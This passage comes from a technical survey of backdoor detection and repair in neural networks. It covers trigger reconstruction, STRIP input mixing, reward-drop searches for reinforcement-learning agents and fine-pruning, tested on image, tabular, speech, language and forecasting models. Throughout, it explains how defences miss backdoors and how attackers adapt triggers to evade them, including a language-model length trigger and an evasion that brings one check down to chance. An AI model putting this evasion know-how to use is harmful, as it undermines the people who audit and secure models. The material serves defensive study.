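The defender therefore needs information from outside the model. An expert on forests could judge whether a given elevation should predict a given type of tree. A clean model for the same task would also help, because a column that pushes both models to the same class probably reflects a real pattern. But a defender who can train a good clean model may not need the suspect one.

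### Judging each class on its own

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) presents a method that does not compare classes. One of their earlier methods searched for a separate change for each ordered pair of classes, which gives 42 values to compare instead of 7 when there are seven classes, but still only two when there are two. The new method measures how well a change found for one sample works on others, rather than the size of the change.

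The defender takes a clean sample from one class and finds the smallest change that moves it to the other class, then applies the same change to the other samples from the first class. In a clean image classifier, the smallest change for one picture usually fails on another, but in a backdoored classifier it is often close to the trigger, which works on almost every picture.

The expected transferability (ET) of a class is the probability that a change found for one random sample also works on another. If the defender has 20 samples and the change found for one works on 15 of the other 19, that sample contributes 15/19, or 0.79. The ET estimate is the average over all 20 samples. Several changes may be almost equally small, so the defender repeats the search from random starting points and counts a sample if any of the changes works on it. In the tests, the search stopped when four repetitions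 in a row had added no new samples.

Xiang and colleagues flag a class if ET is above 1/2. To see where this threshold comes from, take two random samples from the same class. Let $P_{\text{both}}$ be the probability that each sample's change works on the other, and $P_{\text{none}}$ the probability that neither does. The two samples are interchangeable, so the chance of success is ET in either direction. Adding the two directions counts pairs that work both ways twice, which gives $2\,\mathrm{ET} = P_{\text{both}} + (1 - P_{\text{none}})$, or

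$$\mathrm{ET} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,(P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{none}}).$$

If most pairs in a clean model fail in both directions, $P_{\text{none}}$ is larger than $P_{\text{both}}$ and ET is below 1/2. In a model with a working backdoor, most pairs succeed in both directions and ET is close to 1. The 1/2 threshold doesn't depend on the number of classes or the size of the input.

Xiang and colleagues checked the empirical assumption about clean models on six clean image classifiers. For most pairs of pictures, a change that worked on both had to be larger than the change needed for either alone. This suggests that neither picture's own change would have worked on the other.

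They tested the method on two-class problems drawn from six image collections, using 20 clean images per class. For triggers that add a pattern to the existing pixel values, it correctly identified the attacks in 136 of 145 backdoored models and raised no false alarms in 145 clean ones. For triggers that replace a patch, it identified the attacks in 103 of 105 backdoored models but also flagged 14 of the 145 clean ones. Mask size could also separate target classes from others within one image collection, but the right threshold depended on image size, so a defender without clean models for comparison would not know where to set it.

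The method also works with more classes if the defender treats all classes except the suspected target as a single class. In nine models with one to three backdoors each, the highest ET was between 0.65 and 0.99, while in three clean models it was at most 0.27. Neural Cleanse is less suited to models with several backdoors because it relies on most labels being clean.

Pleiter and colleagues recommend this method for two-class problems, though they did not run it on their tables. It solves the problem with the anomaly index, but a decisive column can still cause false alarms. Suppose a clean model approves everyone who earns more than 50,000 dollars and refuses everyone else. A refused applicant who earns 40,000 needs just over 10,000 more to be approved. The same raise is enough for any refused applicant who earns more than that, but not for those who earn less.

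In each pair of refused applicants, the change that gets the lower earner approved also works for the higher earner, but not the other way round. Both $P_{\text{both}}$ and $P_{\text{none}}$ are therefore 0, and ET is exactly 1/2. This puts the clean model at the threshold, and a search that overshoots slightly would push ET above it.

The result is worse if the search overwrites values, as Neural Cleanse does. Setting income to 51,000 dollars gets every refused applicant approved, so ET is 1, the same as for a perfect backdoor. Real models use more than one column, but the loan model in which one value of "sub_grade" decided more than 90% of predictions comes close. Xiang and colleagues expect their method to work on other types of data, but they tested it only on images.

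### Searching for a loss of reward

The search for a target label works even less well for controllers. Gong and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their 36 poisoned controllers, nine for each of three simulated robots (Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D) and nine for a car with a camera. It detected only two, one for Walker2D and one for the car. These counts cover only poisoned controllers, so Neural Cleanse may flag clean ones just as often.

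Gong and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a single target action to search for in their attack. The results for the car support this explanation. Its input was an image and its trigger was a small white patch, the kind Neural Cleanse was designed to find. The method still missed eight of the nine controllers.

A backdoor of this kind consistently makes the controller perform badly when the trigger is present. In *BIRD*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023; a different group from the one behind activation clustering) use this effect to detect and remove backdoors in agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their method works on a finished agent and requires no knowledge of the attack or access to the training process. They say it needs only a clean environment, one without the attacker's trigger, in which to run the agent.

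As Fang and colleagues describe it, BIRD first searches for a change to the agent's observations, called a pseudo-trigger. The defender then runs the agent with and without the pseudo-trigger and records the rewards. A drop in reward with the pseudo-trigger present counts as evidence of a backdoor if it exceeds the largest continuous drop without it plus the standard deviation. For example, if the largest drop without it is 5 points and the standard deviation is 1.5, the drop with it must exceed 6.5 points.

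Fang and colleagues tested BIRD on nine StarCraft agents backdoored with the *BLAST* attack, one for each combination of three learning algorithms and three battles. BIRD detected two of them. In these attacks, the trigger takes five time steps and the agent misbehaves for the next 20 or 40. The researchers attribute the misses to this delay, because BIRD looks for a loss of reward while the pseudo-trigger is present, and much of the damage comes later.

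Neither the delay nor the strength of the attack explains why BIRD caught two of the agents. One of the detected backdoors reduced the team's win rate to zero, but BIRD missed another that had the same effect in the same battle. The other detected backdoor was among the weaker ones, leaving the team with a win rate of 16.7%. Fang and colleagues did not report a test with an immediate trigger in the same battles, so it is unclear how well BIRD would have done in them against a simpler attack.

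A search that measures reward over a longer period might cope better with delays. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo and colleagues, 2023), which deals with competitive games, relies on the observation that a backdoored agent's total reward falls noticeably several steps after the trigger. According to Fang and colleagues, it trains a policy to lower the suspect agent's reward, so the trigger it finds can be a series of moves. Guo and colleagues report accurate detection across various agents and games. Fang and colleagues did not test the method, and it would need adapting to their agents, which cooperate.

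A search for triggers that reduce an agent's reward can be misled by an important sensor reading, just as a search on tabular data can be misled by a decisive column. For example, a traffic controller needs to know the distance to the car in front. If someone changes that reading from 5 metres to 50, even a clean controller may accelerate and crash. The large drop in reward shows only that the controller relies on its sensors, so comparing rewards with and without the false reading does not reveal whether the controller has a backdoor.

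The defender can reduce this problem by searching only for situations that can occur, with accurate readings. The traffic controller that Wang, Sarkar and colleagues attacked in *Stop-and-Go* reads two speeds and a gap, so this search is feasible. Taking 100 values for each gives a million states, and a computer can quickly calculate the controller's action in all of them. A small region of hard braking surrounded by gentle acceleration would stand out if the grid were fine enough to include it. The same grid for a robot with 11 sensor values would have $10^{22}$ states, which is too many to check.

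## Mixing inputs at run time

STRIP, the run-time check developed by Gao and colleagues, tests each input as it arrives, whereas trigger reconstruction has to find the trigger before anyone uses it. STRIP works very well on photographs. On other data, its performance depends on whether the trigger still works after the input is mixed with others and whether the model returns probabilities for a list of classes.

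### How STRIP scores an input

When an input arrives, the defender draws $N$ clean samples at random and blends each with a copy of the input. The model then gives every blend a probability for each class. If there are $M$ classes and $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for blend $n$, the input's score is

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}\Big).$$

The part in brackets is the Shannon entropy of one prediction, in bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log_2 M$ when all $M$ classes are equally likely (about 3.32 bits for ten classes). The defender flags the input if the average entropy over all blends falls below a threshold.

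The invented example below has ten classes and four blends, and omits classes with a probability of 0. Gao and colleagues mostly used 100 blends.

| Blend | Clean input: probabilities | Entropy | Triggered input: probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.14 |
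| 4 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average | | 1.24 | | 0.08 |

To set the threshold, the defender scores some clean inputs and chooses what share of them it is acceptable to flag by mistake (the false rejection rate). The share of triggered inputs that pass is the false acceptance rate. In one 2019 test on CIFAR-10, clean photographs scored 0.97 bits on average, and a threshold of 0.28 bits gave a false rejection rate of 1%. The highest score among 2,000 triggered photographs was less than a hundred-millionth of a bit.

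Gao and colleagues describe the score as the randomness of the predicted classes across blends, but the formula averages the uncertainty within each prediction and ignores whether the predicted class changes. If a clean 8 was classified as a 3 when blended with a 3, and as a 5 when blended with a 5, each with 99% probability, the score would be 0.08, as low as for the triggered input in the table. STRIP therefore needs blends that make a clean model's predictions uncertain. Two overlapping photographs usually do. The margin was smaller for handwritten digits, where clean inputs scored only 0.196 on average and 1.85% of digits with a square trigger passed a threshold that rejected 1% of clean ones.

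### Why the trigger survives in a photograph

A white square in the corner of a digit image stays visible after blending with another digit image, because the same corner of the other image is usually empty. The two digits overlap in the middle and obscure each other, so the square may be the clearest feature left.

STRIP can also detect large or faint triggers. In 2019, it made no errors on a cartoon trigger that covered the whole photograph at 70% transparency. With a small trigger at 90% transparency, it missed 0.10% of triggered photographs at a false rejection rate of 0.5%. These models evidently still responded to a much weaker version of the trigger.

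Later attacks remove that robustness. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) studies backdoors in which the attacker has deliberately lowered the attack success rate. Their triggers quickly stopped working as the disturbance grew stronger, and the scores of triggered inputs overlapped substantially with those of clean ones. Gao and colleagues had tried a related attack, in which the attacker also trains the model to give random answers on blends that contain the trigger. Clean and triggered photographs then had similar scores, but the clean ones scored above 3.0, close to the maximum, which would make a defender suspicious. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that STRIP does not work against triggers that affect only inputs from certain classes.

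### Text and speech

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, a 2019 follow-up by Gao and others, keeps the same score but changes how inputs are mixed. Words can't be averaged, so the defender replaces a random 70% of them with words from another text, choosing those most characteristic of that text to make the disturbance stronger. For speech, the defender overlays another recording on the input.

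The table gives false acceptance rates at two false rejection rates. The speech models recognise spoken digits, one from the raw sound wave and the other from a spectrogram.

| Task and model | Classes | 3% of clean inputs rejected | 1% of clean inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and traffic signs, four models | 10 or 43 | 0% | 0% |
| Film reviews, mixed with any review | 2 | 10.3% | 24.0% |
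| Film reviews, mixed with the opposite class | 2 | 2.05% | 7.10% |
| Consumer complaints, recurrent network | 10 | 3.50% | 19.6% |
| Consumer complaints, convolutional network | 10 | 0.15% | 6.10% |
| Speech, raw sound | 10 | 5.30% | 7.10% |
| Speech, spectrogram | 10 | 5.45% | 7.80% |

The paper's summary figures are more favourable. Its 1.1% for text is the average of 2.05% and 0.15% and leaves out the 3.50%. Its 3.55% for audio covers only the raw-sound model and excludes triggered recordings that failed to produce the attacker's answer. That exclusion is reasonable because a trigger that doesn't work does no harm, but it made almost no difference for the spectrogram model.

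STRIP gave similar results on raw sound and spectrograms, so its input doesn't have to be an image. The disturbance must still leave the trigger working, and the trigger in these tests was a noise that lasted for the whole recording. *SpeechGuard* (2026) also adds its disturbances directly to the sound wave.

The text triggers survived because they were long. The one for film reviews had seven words, and if the defender replaces 70% of the words, the chance that all seven disappear is only about 8%. Evidently, part of the trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) shows that mixing can fail in a language model when the trigger is the length of the text. The backdoor switches on at about 90 tokens (words or parts of words), and STRIP adds about 60. Inputs of 25 to 34 tokens therefore often stayed too short to activate it, and their scores were close to those of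 a clean model.

### What mixing does to a table row

Suppose a loan application carries a trigger made up of in-range values: a loan of 10,000 dollars, a term of 36 months and 10 years in the same job. The defender blends this application half-and-half with a clean one.

| Column | Triggered row | Clean row | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount (dollars) | 10,000 | 24,000 | 17,000 |
| Term (months) | 36 | 60 | 48 |
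| Years in job | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Monthly repayment without interest (dollars) | 278 | 400 | 339 |
| Housing (owns, rents, lives with family) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

The blend describes an impossible loan. The applicant half owns and half rents, the lender might not offer 48-month terms, and repaying 17,000 dollars over 48 months takes 354 dollars a month, not the blended 339. With or without a backdoor, the model may return almost any probabilities for such a row.

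All three trigger values have also changed. A fixed trigger in a table is a set of exact values. Genuine rows with nearby values have other labels, so the model may have learned to respond only to values very close to the trigger. Blending leaves a value unchanged only if the clean row has the same value. Suppose 10% of clean applicants want 10,000 dollars, 70% choose 36 months and 30% have spent 10 years in their job. If these values are independent, only about 2 blends in 100 keep the whole trigger.

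Blending can erase even a conspicuous trigger. Pleiter and colleagues placed their out-of-range triggers above the column's maximum by 10% of its range. In a column that runs from 0 to 100, the trigger is 110, and blending it equally with a clean value of 40 gives an ordinary 75. The result stays above 100 only if the clean value is above 90. Giving the incoming row 90% of the weight would preserve the trigger in most blends, but clean rows would then change so little that many would also keep their original prediction.

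Swapping whole columns between rows, as the text version does with words, avoids blending categories and leaves the other values unchanged. But if the defender swaps 70% of the columns, a three-column trigger stays complete in only about 3% of the copies. At 20%, it stays complete in about half, but clean rows also keep most of their values. Part of a trigger may not be enough to activate the backdoor, since Pleiter and colleagues found that one of two trigger columns did not always do so.

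This analysis of tables is based on reasoning rather than tests. Neither Pleiter and colleagues nor *CatBack* ran STRIP on their tables. Experiments in *Low-ASR Backdoors* support the general point that STRIP fails when mixing weakens the trigger, but the effect of half-categories and inconsistent rows on the scores is still untested.

### Two classes and at most one bit

With two classes, the entropy of a prediction can't exceed 1 bit. It is 1 bit when both classes are equally likely, 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 90%, and 0.08 bits when one has a probability of 99%. All scores therefore fall within less than a third of the range available with ten classes.

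Clean inputs can also score low. If the two classes are equally common, about half the random partners come from the input's own class, and a blend of two favourable film reviews usually still looks favourable. In the 2019 film-review test, the false acceptance rate fell from 10.3% to 2.05% when the defender chose partners only from the class the model had not predicted.

This remedy may be difficult to apply to unbalanced tables. In the credit-card data, almost all transactions are genuine. The model will probably classify blends of two genuine transactions as genuine, so their scores should be close to 0. A backdoor that makes frauds pass as genuine produces the same low scores. Mixing each apparently genuine transaction with known frauds might distinguish backdoored frauds from genuine transactions, but the defender would need a clean collection of frauds, and the data set contains only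 492.

Noisy tables could have the opposite problem. Models for the loan data are often wrong, so many clean applications may score close to 1 bit. A triggered application would then stand out if the model stayed confident on its blends. But low confidence can also hide triggered inputs. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) tested STRIP on models trained to perform well on small groups in the data and found no threshold that caught triggered inputs without also flagging clean ones. The paper attributes this to the strong regularisation used in this training, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. It makes the outputs less confident, so all inputs have high entropy.

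### A radio classifier

STRIP can measure entropy properly on a sensor classifier with many classes, but the trigger can still be a problem. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, tested STRIP on a network that sorts radio signals into 11 modulation types. Their trigger is the distortion that a power amplifier adds when a signal is too strong for it. The attack succeeded about 95% of the time with 5% of the training signals altered.

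Clean signals had an average entropy of 1.83 and triggered ones 1.81, so STRIP could not tell them apart. Salmi and Bogucka think this is because the distortion changes the signal's amplitude but not its structure. The high entropy of triggered signals also suggests that the backdoor often stopped working after STRIP mixed in another signal. Mixing changes the amplitude too, so it may have altered the trigger. Salmi and Bogucka don't report how often triggered signals still got the attacker's label after mixing, which would test this explanation, or how STRIP performed against a simpler trigger on the same network.

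With sensor data, the defender must also choose how to handle time. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) sets up STRIP for networks that process streams of timed events, mixing each input with 100 clean ones and averaging the network's outputs over time before computing the entropy. The paper notes that what a defence can detect depends on the stage at which it combines the time steps. For example, averaging the input over time removes a trigger that consists only of the timing of events.

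### Forecasts and control loops

When an input fits two classes about equally well, a classifier divides its probability between them, which raises the entropy. A controller whose input supports braking and accelerating equally may output an acceleration near zero, and that number gives no sign of the uncertainty. Models with continuous outputs usually return no probabilities, so the defender has to compare the outputs for different blends instead.

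For forecasting, Nguyen and colleagues replaced entropy with the variance of the forecasts across 100 blends, rescaled and averaged over channels and future time steps. An input is suspicious if its forecasts hardly vary. But a clean input can also have low variance, for example if it is a steady series that leads to similar forecasts whatever the defender mixes in.

*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) adapted STRIP to a controller that uses camera images. The controller contains a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the effects of actions. A planner tries many sequences of actions in the simulator, then carries out the first action of the best one. The researchers put the backdoor in the simulator. To detect triggered images, they made eight blends of each camera image and used the cosine to measure how closely the planned actions agreed. The cosine is 1 for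 actions in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones.

The measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a random triggered image scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. It was 1.00 for a red patch but only 0.72 for a faint pattern added to the whole image, because blending weakened the pattern. Comparing the simulator's internal descriptions of the blends, instead of the planned actions, raised the AUC for the faint pattern to 1.00. An attacker who prepared for this check reduced its AUC to 0.49, no better than chance, and the trigger still took control in 96% of the runs in which it appeared.

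These results concern images, and the cosine would be much less useful for the traffic controller in *Stop-and-Go*, whose only output is an acceleration. The cosine of two single numbers is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if their signs differ. In smooth traffic, the controller might output gentle acceleration for every blend, so the cosine would always be 1 and a clean state would look as suspicious as possible.

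How long extra predictions take depends on the model. In the 2019 tests on traffic signs, making and classifying ten blends took 6.1 milliseconds, against 4.6 for a single ordinary prediction, because a graphics card can process many images together. Extra predictions should also be fast for the small network in the traffic controller. A planner, however, has to run a complete search for every blend. If one search takes 15 milliseconds and the controller has to act every 20, nine searches in a row take 135 milliseconds, nearly seven times as long as the controller has. Riaño and colleagues consider the version that compares actions impractical for real-time control.

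A lender can pass a flagged application to an employee, but a moving car can't wait for someone to review its sensor readings. Even if the warning is fast and accurate, the car's controller needs a safe action to fall back on until new readings arrive.

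## Repairing the model without finding the trigger

A defender who can't recognise triggered inputs can still try to disable the backdoor by fine-pruning the network. On tables, this has removed some backdoors almost completely and left others nearly intact.

### How fine-pruning works

The defender runs clean samples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ through the network and averages the output of each neuron in a chosen layer. In the networks that Liu and colleagues used in 2018, neuron $k$ computes

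$$a_k(x) = \max\big(0,\ w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k\big), \qquad \bar a_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_k(x_i),$$

where $h(x)$ is the output of the previous layer, $w_k$ and $b_k$ are numbers learned in training, and $\bar a_k$ is the neuron's average activity. The defender removes the neuron with the lowest average, measures accuracy on clean data, and repeats this until accuracy falls below a chosen limit, then retrains the rest.

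Pruning relies on the backdoor sitting in neurons that clean data leave idle. In the 2018 tests, the first neurons pruned responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next neurons responded only to the trigger, and when they were removed the attack success rate fell sharply while clean accuracy held. Clean accuracy fell only when the pruning reached neurons that clean inputs activated. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, and had to remove between 68% and 82% of its neurons to disable the backdoors.

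Retraining without pruning often fails because of the same idle neurons. If a neuron outputs 0 for every clean sample, small changes to its weights don't affect the error on those samples, so retraining leaves them unchanged. On the speech recogniser, retraining alone lowered the attack success rate from 77% to 44%, while fine-pruning lowered it to 2%.

Pruning alone works poorly if the attacker has made the backdoor share neurons with normal behaviour. Against this attack on the speech recogniser, pruning enough to cut the success rate to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. But clean data activate the shared neurons, so retraining can change them, and fine-pruning, which combines pruning with retraining, cut the success rate to 0%.

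None of these steps uses the position of a pixel, a common scale or the number of classes. The assumption is about how a network stores a backdoor, not what its input looks like, so researchers can also try the method on tables and forecasting models. It doesn't apply to decision trees, which have no neurons. Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and said they could not be sure it would work on other kinds. The method still does fairly well on images. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), none of the other pruning methods tested improved on its median performance.

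### Which layers to prune in a transformer

Pleiter and colleagues tried fine-pruning on FT-Transformer, trained on the forest-cover data with a trigger in a single column. The two main kinds of layer in a transformer are attention layers, which combine information from different columns, and feed-forward layers, which process the result. The defender has to decide whether to prune one kind or both.

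They pruned only the feed-forward layers. They expected the attention layers to contribute little to the backdoor, because a model can recognise a one-column trigger without comparing columns. When they pruned the attention layers too, removing the backdoor reduced clean accuracy by twice as much, which they took as confirmation. The result shows that normal predictions depend on the attention layers, but part of the backdoor could still have been in those layers. Their argument also doesn't cover in-range triggers, which depend on a combination of three columns, and they report no test of fine-pruning against these triggers.

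Before the repair, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time and clean accuracy was 95.4%. Pruning cut the success rate to 1.7%, but accuracy fell to 70.2%. Retraining with 20,000 clean rows, a fifth of them set aside for validation, raised accuracy to 92.1% and the success rate to 4.2%. The repaired model made about 1.7 times as many errors on clean rows as the original.

Removing the backdoor required pruning about half of the neurons in the feed-forward layers. Clean accuracy fell steadily during pruning, but the attack success rate began to fall only after about 20% of the neurons had been removed. Pleiter and colleagues saw the same pattern in the 2018 attack designed to resist pruning. They suggest that the backdoor in this case may share neurons with normal behaviour, although nobody designed it to.

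This makes it hard to know when to stop pruning. Pleiter and colleagues knew the trigger and could measure the attack success rate, but a real defender can measure only clean accuracy. A defender who stopped after losing 4 percentage points, in line with the 2018 rule, would have stopped well before accuracy fell to 70.2%, probably with much of the backdoor still working. Retraining might then have removed the rest, as it did with shared neurons in 2018. Pleiter and colleagues don't report how well retraining works after lighter pruning or without any pruning.

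### Heavier pruning, weaker results

Tajalli and colleagues pruned up to 90% of the feed-forward neurons in FT-Transformer and SAINT, then retrained the models for five epochs (passes through the retraining data). In SAINT they also pruned the layer before the output. The table compares the models before and after this treatment, in per cent. The second column gives the target class's share of all rows.

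| Data | Target class | FT-Transformer: attack success | FT-Transformer: clean accuracy | SAINT: attack success | SAINT: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 24 | 99.6 → 25.4 | 86.4 → 85.3 | 93.4 → 84.3 | 85.7 → 87.9 |
| Bank marketing | 47 | 99.9 → 23.3 | 86.4 → 80.9 | 100 → 99.96 | 85.9 → 86.9 |
| Credit-card transactions | 0.2 | 99.98 → 0.15 | 99.95 → 99.95 | 99.9 → 91.5 | 99.94 → 99.95 |
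| HIGGS | 53 | 100 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 77.2 | 99.95 → 77.7 | 80.6 → 78.9 |
| Forest cover | 49 | 100 → 98.74 | 96.3 → 79.3 | 99.97 → 65.5 | 96.7 → 90.6 |

The clearest success is FT-Transformer on the credit-card data. The repaired model labelled 0.15% of triggered transactions as fraud. About 0.17% of all transactions are fraudulent, so if the triggered test rows included real frauds, those labels could all be correct. The model also still detected most fraud in clean data. Its error rate there was 0.05%, so even if every error was a missed fraud, it caught about 70% of them.

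The other figures need a similar comparison. A census model that ignored the trigger would still give the target label to roughly a quarter of the rows, so 25.4% may mean the backdoor is gone. The same applies to FT-Transformer on the bank data. On HIGGS, 64% is only 11 percentage points above the target class's share. These comparisons are rough because they assume the test rows contain the classes in their usual proportions. Tajalli and colleagues don't report how often the trigger works on a clean model.

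That allowance does not explain the result for SAINT on the bank data, where clean accuracy recovered fully but the attack still succeeded 99.96% of the time. On forest cover, the repaired FT-Transformer lost 17 points of accuracy and still had the backdoor. In a further test on poker hands, which have ten classes, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time with SAINT and 75% with FT-Transformer.

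Tajalli and colleagues suggest that models use more neurons for large or complicated data sets, while a few are enough for a simple one. This fits some of the FT-Transformer results, but the credit-card table gave the cleanest repair despite having almost nine times as many rows as the census table. It doesn't fit SAINT, whose backdoor survived best on the smallest table.

### Why the two studies disagree

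Both studies pruned the feed-forward layers of FT-Transformer on the forest data. In one study, removing half of the neurons and retraining left an attack success rate of 4.2%. In the other, removing up to 90% left it at 98.74%. Too little pruning therefore can't explain why the attack survived in the second study, but the experiments differed in several other ways.

The trigger in *CatBack* can shift many columns at once, whereas the one used by Pleiter and colleagues changed a single column. Neither repair pruned the attention layers, which may help the model recognise a pattern spread over several columns. SAINT also has attention layers that compare rows with one another, which might be why its backdoors were harder to remove on the two-class tables.

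Tajalli and colleagues also tuned their trigger on a clean model, so that it pushed rows towards the target class even before poisoning. Part of its effect may therefore come from patterns the model needs for its normal work, which fine-pruning is meant to preserve. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* supports this explanation with evidence from unpoisoned image classifiers. Some triggers found in these models worked as well after fine-pruning as before, which the paper attributes to features learned from ordinary data.

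This effect can be strong in tabular malware data. *PBP* reports that the trigger of Severi and colleagues, made of values typical of harmless programs, fools even a clean classifier up to 90% of the time. Retraining a backdoored classifier on a clean tenth of the training data left the attack success rate above 99%. But a backdoor can evidently survive retraining even when its trigger doesn't rely on normal patterns. A second trigger, for Android apps, worked on a clean classifier only 0.01% of the time, yet ordinary retraining left its success rate between 82% and 100%.

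The amount of retraining differed too. Pleiter and colleagues continued until the model stopped improving, while Tajalli and colleagues stopped after five epochs and don't state how many clean rows they used. Their repaired FT-Transformer had low accuracy on forest cover, which suggests that it had not recovered from the pruning. More retraining might have weakened the backdoor, although SAINT regained its accuracy on the bank data without losing the backdoor.

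The choice of target label could also matter. In *CatBack*, the target on forest cover was the most common class, with 49% of the rows. In Pleiter and colleagues' other forest-cover tests, the target class had only 6,075 training rows, or about 1.6%. A damaged model that defaults to common classes will often give the attacker's label in the first case and rarely in the second. This could explain some of the gap, but not a success rate of 98.74%. Neither team tested its repair on the other's trigger, so the contribution of each difference is unknown.

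### Repairs that target particular neurons

*PBP* describes a repair that doesn't require the backdoor neurons to be idle. It uses batch-normalisation layers, which record the average and spread of their inputs during training. If the training data were poisoned, these records also reflect the poisoned samples. The defender trains a second network on clean data, forcing its averages and spreads to match the records, and notes which neurons change most during this training. The defender then adds noise to the suspect network's weights and retrains it, reversing the updates to those neurons in every other step.

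On the Windows malware data, this method lowered the attack success rate to between 15% and 18%, well below the rate for a clean classifier. Clean accuracy fell from 99% to about 96.5%, partly because the repaired model flagged more harmless programs as malware. On the Android data, the attack success rate fell to between 1% and 13%. The method can't be used on networks without batch normalisation.

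Retraining the whole model on changed data gave uneven results. In one *CatBack* experiment, Tajalli and colleagues imitated a change in the population by altering a quarter of the columns in all test rows and in a quarter of the training rows. After retraining, the attack succeeded against TabNet 19% of the time on the census data and 24% on forest cover. Against SAINT, it still succeeded 99% and 92% of the time. The altered test columns may also have damaged the trigger, so the drop for TabNet isn't necessarily due to retraining.

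### The cost of trusted data

All of these repairs except retraining on changed data need data that the defender can trust. Someone who sent their own records to a training service may already have enough. A company that bought or collected its records from outside has to find out which ones are clean. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) list defences that assume between 100 and 10,000 verified samples, and point out that every additional sample adds to the work of checking. Pleiter and colleagues used 20,000 rows.

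People can check photographs by eye, at least for wrong labels. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) asked 48 professional annotators to inspect sets of 1,000 small photographs, a tenth of them poisoned. The annotators missed about 8% of the poisoned photographs when the attacker had changed only the label, and about 11% when the attacker had changed both image and label. They missed over 86% when the attacker had changed the image but left the label correct, which is hardly better than guessing.

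In a table, even labels can't be checked at a glance. Most people can see that a stop sign is not a speed limit sign, but a row of transaction data doesn't show whether the customer authorised the payment. The bank would have to ask the customer or consult a separate record. An electricity company might need a second meter to verify a reading. Pleiter and colleagues write that tables were "primarily made for machines", and *CatBack* notes that judging whether two medical values belong together may take a specialist.

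A repair can fail if the check on the clean data misses some poisoned rows. Suppose a backdoor neuron outputs 10 for a triggered row and 0 for a clean one. If 1% of the supposedly clean rows carry the trigger, the neuron's average activity is 0.1, which may be enough to save it from pruning. In a set of 20,000 rows, the model would also be retrained on 200 poisoned ones. In one of Pleiter and colleagues' experiments, 37 poisoned rows in a training set of about 370,000 were enough to plant a backdoor in TabNet.

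Zeng and colleagues measured how such contamination affects two other repair methods for image classifiers. When 30 of 1,000 images were poisoned, the attack success rate after a repair based on Neural Cleanse was 63%, compared with 19% when all the images were clean. For a method called I-BAU, 8 poisoned images raised the attack success rate from 13% to 82%.

*SAGE* reduces the number of samples to check by using verified poisoned samples as well as clean ones. It uses a network trained on a separate image collection to compare each training image with both kinds. Han and colleagues expect this network to work on new collections because standard image sets have similar visual statistics. A table of loans and a table of forest plots have no columns in common, so a defender can't transfer a network between them in the same way.

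*PBP* suggests collecting clean samples from public malware archives, and its method worked on Android apps with fewer than 1,000 of them. But it warns that attackers could contaminate public repositories, and it assumes the defender can verify the samples, for example through independent labelling.

A defender with 20,000 trusted rows could also discard the suspect model and train a new one on them. Repair is much faster for large image networks. Liu and colleagues retrained one in under an hour, while training it from scratch can take more than six days. The saving is probably smaller for many tabular models, especially decision trees. Pleiter and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a new model trained only on their 20,000 clean rows, so it is unclear whether the repaired model's 92.1% accuracy is worth the remaining risk.

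## Forecasting from sensor data: thirteen adapted defences and two new ones

Fine-pruning is one of the few image defences that have had some effect on forecasting models. Outlier detectors and run-time checks have mostly failed. Two newer defences, TimeGuard and SafeTime, address some of the reasons for these failures.

Predicting road traffic is a typical forecasting task. PEMS03, a public data set, contains readings from 358 traffic detectors in California at five-minute intervals, and each detector is a channel. In the usual test, a model takes the last 12 values from every channel, which cover an hour, and predicts the next 12, so its input and output each contain 4,296 numbers. The training samples, called windows, each cover 24 time steps and start one step apart, so each window shares 23 steps with the next.

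An attacker who can alter the training data replaces a few values in some channels with a trigger, then replaces the values that follow with a chosen pattern, such as a sudden peak. A model trained on this data predicts the same pattern when the trigger appears in the latest readings.

Nguyen and colleagues presented their evaluation of thirteen defences at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Besides PEMS03, they used a 21-channel set of weather measurements and ETTm1, a 7-channel record of the temperature and load of electricity transformers. They trained three forecasting models (FEDformer, SimpleTM and TimesNet) on each data set. Of their three main attacks, Random uses one fixed random trigger, FreqBack-TSF optimises a single trigger, and BackTime generates a different trigger for each window. By default, the attacker chose 3% of the time steps and 30% of the channels.

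They changed the defences as little as possible, mainly by replacing accuracy with forecasting error. Spectral signatures needs groups of samples with the same label, so they clustered the windows by activation into 5, 10 or 20 groups and reported results for the number that worked best. A real defender couldn't choose the number that way, so these results may be somewhat better than the defence would achieve in practice. Neural Cleanse and activation clustering were not among the thirteen because they need a list of labels.

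### How to rate a defence without labels

Nguyen and colleagues measure two errors. The clean error is the average distance between clean forecasts and the true values. The triggered error is the average distance between triggered forecasts and the attacker's pattern, so a higher triggered error is better for the defender.

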